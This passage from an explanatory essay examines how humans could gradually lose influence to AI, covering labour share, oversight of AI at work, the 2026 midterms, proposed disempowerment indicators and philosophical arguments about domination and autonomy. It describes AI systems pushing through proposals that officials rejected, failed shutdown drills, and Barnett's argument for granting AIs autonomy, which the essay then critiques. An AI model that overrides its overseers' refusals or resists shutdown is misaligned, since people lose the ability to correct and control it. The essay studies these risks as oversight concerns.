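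AI may have contributed to those profits without replacing many workers. A chip company whose sales double because of new data centres can earn far more without hiring many more people. Workers' share of income can also fall while their pay rises. If total income grows by 6 percent and pay by 4 percent, a share of 50 percent falls to about 49 percent.

The labour share would also be a late warning of lost economic influence, because it measures what workers receive, not what would happen if they stopped working. A hospital might keep paying its nurses well for years after machines could replace them, because of a contract or out of loyalty. The nurses would already have lost their bargaining power, but the labour share would not yet have changed.

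### Supervising AI at work

Records from inside companies show more directly what people still do. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) studied more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. Where these companies used generative AI, employees increasingly supervised tasks they had previously done themselves. Some customer service staff, for example, now oversee a chatbot's conversations with customers. Machinists went through a similar change when computers began to control their mills.

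Supervisory jobs differ greatly in quality. People who run nuclear power stations have interesting, well-paid work, while those who watch over automated factory equipment often earn less. Armstrong and Shah found no consistent effect of AI on the skills jobs required. Employers had much choice in how they used AI, and employees could often decide how to use it in their own work. The study relied largely on interviews at big companies that were still experimenting with AI, and Google paid for part of it.

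A supervisor may have formal power over an AI, but her effective power depends on whether she has the time and knowledge to disagree with it. Someone who checks 40 insurance claims in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each, but only 12 seconds if AI raises the number to 2,400. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes a paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi. They argue that people may pay less attention when an AI keeps asking for their approval, and that using automation for a long time may erode the skills they need to supervise it.

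This change probably shows up first at AI companies, because they use their own systems heavily. In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company also saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. In late November, one of its leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to suggest otherwise, calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

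The 88 percent figure shows people are still involved in most changes, but not how much they decide. "Steering" could mean a week of design work or a one-line instruction, and a corrected typing error counts the same as a new way of training models. A more useful record would show how often engineers rejected or substantially altered what the AI proposed, and whether they were right to. Even that would cover only the influence of one company's staff, not that of the billions of people their work may affect.

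### What the midterms showed

In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of the US Congress by wide margins. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale predicted that AI would top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas for companies.

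The election results may show that voters can still constrain the AI industry. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reported that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and that groups favouring AI safety did well. According to the article, strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Politicians had noticed what worried voters and campaigned on it despite the industry's money.

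The election can also be read as showing very little about AI. Transformer also judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Most members of the new majority probably won their seats on other issues and may give AI a low priority once companies begin to lobby them. Any bill would also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

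Both readings are partly right. The election shows that voters can still replace lawmakers and that AI has become an issue politicians want to talk about. It can't yet show that voters can change what AI companies do, because the new Congress does not meet until January 2027. Most of these voters also have useful jobs and pay taxes, so the result gives little idea of what their votes could achieve if they did neither.

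Duvenaud predicted to Wiblin that politicians would promise to protect people from AI and be unable to deliver. The next few elections will be a better test of this. If Congress passes limits on AI and companies visibly change their behaviour, that would be evidence against his prediction. One failed bill would not confirm it, since popular bills failed in Congress long before AI. It would be more worrying if several successive governments from different parties tried to impose limits and could not.

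### Towards an index of disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output, its role in major company decisions, how much culture it produces, and its use in policy and law. EconoTimes notes that they don't say what level of any measure should prompt action. One of Kulveit's co-authors later called for a "portfolio" of indicators that would also account for important things that are hard to measure. So far these proposals are closer to a list of what to measure than to a working index.

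Most of the proposed indicators measure how much people use AI, not how much influence they have lost. A minister might let AI write nearly all her letters and still make every important decision, while another might use it only for the annual budget and accept whatever budget it produces.

Combining the indicators into one number could also hide a very low score for one kind of influence. Suppose each kind is scored out of 100. A country with 70 for all four has an average of 70, and so does a country with 90 for three of them and 10 for physical influence. The second country may be in much greater danger, because whoever controls its armed forces could take away the other three kinds of influence. Publishing the four scores separately would be safer.

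A better approach is to measure what happens when people say no. Let *p* be the share of an AI system's proposals that take effect when officials approve them, and *q* the share that take effect even though officials object. The officials' effective power over those proposals is then roughly

*p − q*

If 95 percent of the proposals officials approve take effect and 5 percent of those they reject do, the difference is 90 percentage points. If 85 percent of rejected proposals take effect, perhaps because the system resubmits them or nobody can draft an alternative, the difference falls to 10 points, even though the officials have the same legal right to refuse.

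This measure doesn't work for officials who never object. They may have stopped paying attention, or the AI may make very few mistakes. Inspectors could find out which by secretly adding known mistakes to the files. Officials who caught 60 out of 100 would be reading the files, while those who caught two would be approving almost anything.

Similar tests could detect a loss of effective power in each of the four areas:

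| Kind of influence | Formal power that remains | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Workers may strike, and shareholders may vote | Strikes no longer reduce output, and managers carry on as before after losing a shareholder vote |
| Political | Voters can replace the government, and courts can overrule it | Several governments in a row pass limits on AI that change nothing, or officials ignore court rulings |
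| Epistemic | Officials and professionals may overrule an AI | They miss most planted mistakes, or can't do the task when the AI is switched off |
| Physical | Elected leaders command the army, and operators may shut down machines | Shutdown drills fail, or a leader could use force at home without the cooperation of many people |

Some of these signs have innocent explanations. A strike may fail because the union is weak, and a new law may change nothing because Congress wrote it badly. A trend over several years would be stronger evidence than a single bad result, especially if it appeared in several areas at once.

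People could also pass the tests without keeping any real influence. If a law required a person to approve every decision, a company could hire people to click "approve" without reviewing anything. Tests that use planted mistakes are harder to game, but only if the company doesn't know where the mistakes are. Kulveit's co-author warns that governments may have their own reasons to reduce human influence. They might avoid collecting these figures or refuse to publish them, so courts, universities or other independent bodies would need the right to run the tests.

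## Whether influence matters for its own sake

So far, people have needed influence mainly to protect other things, such as their income, land and lives. Suppose they no longer needed it for that, because AI systems governed well and everyone was healthy, rich and safe. People would choose their own friends, hobbies and homes, but nothing they decided would change the course of society. The woman whose government halved her payment would never have to fear another cut. Would she still lose anything by having no influence over society?

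The example assumes that the AI will never fail or turn on people. Anyone who doubts this has a further reason to want influence, but that reason is about safety. The question here is whether influence would still matter if safety were certain.

### Living under a kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that she had lost her freedom. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, he defends the Roman idea that a slave with a kindly master is still unfree. Even if the master never interferes, the slave can do as she likes only while he allows it. Pettit calls the master's power to interfere at will "domination". The philosopher Isaiah Berlin compared a free choice to a row of open doors, and Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could close one.

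He gave the online magazine Persuasion an example from the 1760s. The British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax that American colonists hated, but declared that it could still tax them however it wished. The colonists no longer had to pay the tax, but they still objected to Parliament's power to impose one.

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) applies this view to an AI far more intelligent than people. He writes that the pets of kind owners are still pets. He argues that it would not be enough for the AI to ask people what they want before it acts, because citizens can ultimately check a government by overthrowing it but could not overthrow such an AI. In his view, they would be free only if the AI were unable to act against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could build it that way.

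In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replies that the same reasoning would give people reason to hope that a perfectly good God does not exist, since God could also interfere at will. Luck imagines a future humanity, corrupted by luxury, that decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten it. An AI able to stop the attack would dominate humanity but still make the future better. Luck concludes that people should accept a ruler that interferes only when it is right to do so, but is not confident that a friendly AI would be such a ruler.

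Luck's example shows that other things can matter more than freedom, but people under such a ruler may still have lost something. Luck also compares the ruler to a parent, but most parents expect their power over a child to end.

Another philosopher, Niko Kolodny, thinks the main evil is being inferior to other people. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, explains that for Kolodny only an individual person can be someone's superior. Kolodny worries about the state because the officials behind it are people. On this view, an AI that took orders from nobody would apparently make nobody inferior. Kolodny accepts, though, that being subject to an "alien power" can also be objectionable. If a few executives gave the AI its orders, everyone else would be their inferiors. Kolodny and Pettit may therefore disagree about rule by AI, but both have reason to object to a few people using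 AI to rule everyone else.

Citizens of a democracy also live under a power that none of them could defeat alone. Pettit thinks they can still be free if they share control of the state equally, through elections, courts and protest. Someone who opposes a new prison near her home should have good reason to think that the decision was just tough luck and that officials would have made it even without any ill will. Kolodny objects that a people strong enough to check the state could itself dominate any single citizen. Pettit answers that the people, unlike a government, cannot form and carry out any plan they like. They can act together only in ways the constitution provides for, such as electing a legislature.

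By Pettit's standard, people could let AI make almost every decision and remain free, as long as they could effectively challenge its decisions and dismiss it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, doubts that this would work with an AI far more capable than they are. To challenge a decision, people have to recognise that something is wrong with it. Rost argues that political theory has always tacitly assumed that rulers and the ruled have roughly comparable minds.

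Some theories require less of citizens. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People don't need to understand its reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record. Rost also cites David Estlund's point that knowing best does not give anyone the right to rule. For example, a doctor may know what her neighbour should eat, but she has no right to order him to eat it.

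### A comfortable childhood

Alexis de Tocqueville was more worried about what a mild ruler would do to people's characters. In *Democracy in America*, he imagined a government that looked after its citizens' needs and pleasures and covered society with small, complicated rules. Unlike a good parent, it would try to keep them in childhood. He thought this could happen in a country that still held elections, and that people who had given up running their own affairs would choose their leaders badly.

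In the AI-run society, a bad choice of leader would do no harm, so that part of his argument no longer applies. He could still say that passive, dependent people live worse lives even if they are content. But people might not become passive. Denmark has a large welfare state and many rules, and more than four in five Danes still vote in national elections. Danish elections make a difference, though, and nobody knows how long people would stay active citizens if elections did not. People might still learn responsibility by running families, choirs and football clubs, which an AI government could leave to them.

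### Doing things and having them done

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted while they floated in a tank. Someone in the tank might believe she was writing a great novel. Nozick argues in *The Experience Machine* that people would have reason to refuse the machine, because they want to do things and not only feel as if they were doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, and someone in a tank is neither brave nor kind.

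People in the AI-run society raise real children and climb real mountains, unlike people floating in the tank of Nozick's experience machine. A closer comparison is his result machine, which brings about whatever a person would have achieved in the world. The *Lecture Supplement on Robert Nozick’s “The Experience Machine”* summarises his view that people would refuse this machine too, because they want to live their lives themselves.

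An AI government that passed every law people would have fought for would be a result machine for politics. Suppose one woman campaigns for twenty years to reform a cruel prison system, while another learns one morning that an AI has reformed it. Only the first has achieved something. But the prisoners would much rather have the AI, because they would not have to wait twenty years, and the campaigner's achievement is a poor reason to make them wait.

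Many people share Nozick's intuition about the original machine. In a 2014 study by Dan Weijers, 84 percent of participants were averse to plugging in, according to Philosophy Break's *Does Nozick’s Experience Machine Refute Hedonism?*. But they may have been averse partly because they prefer to keep the life they already have. In 2010, Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, almost half chose to stay. Similarly, people who had grown up under a good AI government might be as reluctant to take back control as people today are to give it up.

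### The case for handing over decisions

Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to give control to aligned AI. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he describes people as selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and argues that aligned AI could be better in every respect. In that case, he says, leaving decisions to people would be like letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He cares whether the decisions are good for people or are what they would have wanted. He adds that handing over control could increase people's effective control, much as a patient is more likely to recover if she lets a surgeon operate.

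How much would people have to value deciding for themselves to refuse? Suppose they get 70 of every 100 major decisions right by their own standards, and AI would get 95 right. Let a right decision be worth 1, and let *v* be the extra value of having made the decision themselves, whatever the outcome. They should keep control only if

*0.70 + v > 0.95*

so *v* must be more than 0.25, or a quarter of the value of a right decision. That might be reasonable when a town is choosing a statue. It is much harder to defend in a pandemic, when a wrong decision could kill thousands of people.

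*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz, 2014) measured something similar in the laboratory. Participants could keep the right to make a choice or let a partner make it. On average, they kept it unless giving it up would leave them about 17 percent better off. So people seem to value deciding for themselves, but only up to a point. The stakes were small, and each participant's decision settled the matter, whereas a single vote almost never does.

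The risk that AI is not really aligned can change the result. Suppose a handover would bring a gain worth 25 points but has a 2 percent chance of going badly wrong. If people could never take back control and would lose 2,000 points, the expected loss is 40 points, which is more than the gain. If they could take back control after losing 200 points, the expected loss is only 4 points. Even someone who places no value on deciding for its own sake should therefore want a handover to be reversible. Davidson's argument is strongest once people have good evidence that the AI is aligned.

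An AI that does what people want also differs from the one in the example, where people's wishes make no difference. It would change the prisons if people changed their minds about them. People would leave the details to the AI but still decide where society was going.

Chin and colleagues count the ability to change one's goals as part of being in control. If a perfectly competent government had locked in the goals of Britain's rulers in 1800, it would have kept slavery in the colonies and denied most people the vote. An AI with locked-in goals might be wiser than the people of its time, but if it weren't, they would have no way to correct it.

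### If AI systems count morally

Matthew Barnett doubts that only humans are entitled to influence. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025), he distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind, in which people lose most of their share of wealth and decisions but keep their rights and may become richer. He compares the peaceful kind to the decline of the aristocracy, which left many aristocrats well off while other people gained.

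He argues that the material a mind is made of should not decide whether it deserves freedom. Parents let their children grow up and gradually take over the world, and he sees no reason to treat an AI with an equally rich mind differently. He asks readers to imagine genetically engineering a child to want only to serve its parents, and forcibly rewriting any wish it develops of its own. He thinks most people would be horrified, yet many researchers plan to treat AI in much the same way. He accepts that caution is sensible for now, because nobody has much experience with how advanced AI behaves.

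In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, Barnett says future AI systems will quite likely be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake. Philosophers have no agreed way to determine whether an AI system is a moral patient. If Barnett is wrong, people could give up most of their influence to systems that cannot benefit from it.

Even if he is right, AI systems differ from children because a company can copy an AI as often as it can afford, while a child becomes only one adult with one vote. If there were 9 AI systems for each person, and all had an equal say, people would have a tenth of the influence. With 999, they would have a thousandth. Whoever paid for the computers could choose how many copies to run. AI systems could therefore deserve good treatment and some legal freedoms without deserving one vote per copy.

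Lukas Finnveden questioned the comparison with the aristocracy in a comment on Barnett's essay. He pointed out that other people overtook the aristocrats by earning wages, but he expects, as Davidson does, that AI systems will earn little more than their running costs. He thinks AI systems would become rich only if people chose to make them rich.

Barnett's argument also depends on influence being valuable. He says it is not enough to protect AI systems from abuse, as adults protect children, because a mature mind should also be able to run its own life. The same must be true of people whom AI protects. His peaceful future meets this standard, since people give up their dominance but keep their legal freedoms and share power with AI.

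### What work and personal control do for people

Evidence about well-being could show whether people benefit from work and control apart from the money these bring. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, tested this with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, where the law bars them from formal jobs. The researchers randomly chose some to do paid work for two months, gave others the same money for answering a weekly survey, and gave the rest only a small survey fee. The workers spent about two and a half hours a day, three days a week, walking around their part of the camp and counting what their neighbours were doing.

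Work raised a combined measure of well-being by 0.21 standard deviations, while money alone raised it by 0.06, which could have been chance. Most of the refugees were depressed at the start, and the job reduced the share with depression by ten percentage points. When the two months ended, about 70 percent of the workers were willing to work another week without pay. Most of these workers still preferred to work when they could have earned about $2.50 for answering a short survey instead.

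The job seems to have helped mainly by making people feel valuable to their families. Men who received only money rated their standing in the family lower and became slightly more depressed, while women improved a little with either work or money. Hussam and colleagues warn that the results may not apply elsewhere, because these were poor, displaced people in a conservative community. Men there expected to support their families, but in a society where machines did all the work, a man without a job might not feel that he had failed anyone. The workers also had no say in what their job was, so the experiment shows the value of useful activity more than that of influence.

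Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin (1976) studied small choices in a Connecticut nursing home. On one floor, 47 residents heard a talk about taking responsibility for their own lives. They could choose a plant to look after and a night to watch a film. On another floor, 44 residents heard that the staff would take care of them. Nurses watered their plants and told them which night to watch the film. Three weeks later, the researchers judged that 93 percent of the first group had improved overall, compared with 21 percent of the second. After 18 months, 7 of the first group and 13 of the second had died.

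This famous result is weak evidence. Langer and Rodin assigned whole floors instead of individual residents, so a kinder nurse or frailer residents on one floor could explain the difference. The researchers later corrected a mistake in their calculations, after which the difference in deaths was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard. In a similar small study, Richard Schulz let some nursing home residents decide when students would visit them. Those residents did better while the visits lasted but declined after they ended, so losing control may be worse than never having had it.

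The Whitehall II study followed more than 10,000 British civil servants from the mid-1980s. In 1997 Hans Bosma, Michael Marmot and their colleagues reported that participants who repeatedly said they had little control over their work had almost twice the odds of developing heart disease. The participants all had office jobs and salaries, so poverty is an unlikely explanation. But Anne Case and Christina Paxson later found that childhood health and family background helped determine who reached the senior grades, where people have more control. Poor health may therefore have led to less control, as well as resulting from it. A 2012 analysis of nearly 200,000 European workers found a smaller effect, a 23 percent higher risk of heart disease among those with demanding jobs and little control.

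These studies give some evidence that useful activity and everyday choices improve people's lives. But choosing a film night or planning a day's work doesn't give people a say in how their country develops. An AI government could leave people all of this personal control, and might even increase it by freeing them from bosses.

### How much control people say they want

In August 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,400 American adults and found that 55 percent wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Among about 1,000 AI experts, the figure was 57 percent. A June 2025 survey of about 5,000 adults found that about six in ten wanted more control. People could have meant very different things by this, from keeping their data private to reaching a human when they phone their bank.

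The 2025 survey also asked how large a role AI should play in particular tasks. Most people accepted a role for AI in forecasting the weather and developing medicines. But about six in ten said it should have no role at all in decisions about how to govern the country.

A 2021 survey by IE University in Spain got a different result when it asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some members of their national parliament with an algorithm. Among Europeans, 51 percent were in favour. Support was 66 percent in Spain, but 69 percent of people in Britain were against. Some supporters might want fewer politicians because they dislike them, without wanting AI to run the country.

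Neither survey told people that the AI would govern well, and neither asked what they would give up to keep a say. A better question would offer a choice between two societies, one with elected human leaders and one in which AI made all the decisions and people lived five years longer. If most people still chose human leaders when the gain was ten years, that would show they value having a say for more than its results. Their answers would still show only what people prefer, which may differ from what would make their lives go well.

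### One's own life and the course of civilisation

Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer studied whether having a political say makes people happier. They used a survey of about 6,000 people in Switzerland, where some cantons make it much easier than others for citizens to demand a referendum. People in cantons with stronger rights were more satisfied with their lives. Foreign residents, most of whom could not vote, benefited less, although they lived under the same policies. This suggested that taking part had value of its own. But when David Dorn and colleagues repeated the analysis with newer data in 2008, they found no reliable link between these rights and life satisfaction once they allowed for differences in language and culture between cantons.

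Losing the right to vote would probably make little direct difference to someone's life. In a country with 10 million voters, an equal share of influence is one ten-millionth, and most people never change the result of an election. If steering society matters for its own sake, it probably matters as something people do together. One singer in a choir of 200 barely affects the sound, but unlike the audience, she has taken part in the performance. Pettit's argument also concerns people as a group, since he holds that they are free only if they can jointly check whoever rules them.

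These are ethical arguments, and reasonable people can reject them. But those who are unsure have a reason to keep their say for now, because they can still hand over more decisions later. Giving it up permanently would also decide the matter for their descendants, who may disagree with them. Waiting might lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented. But people can let AI look for cures, and even run hospitals, without giving up the power to change its goals.
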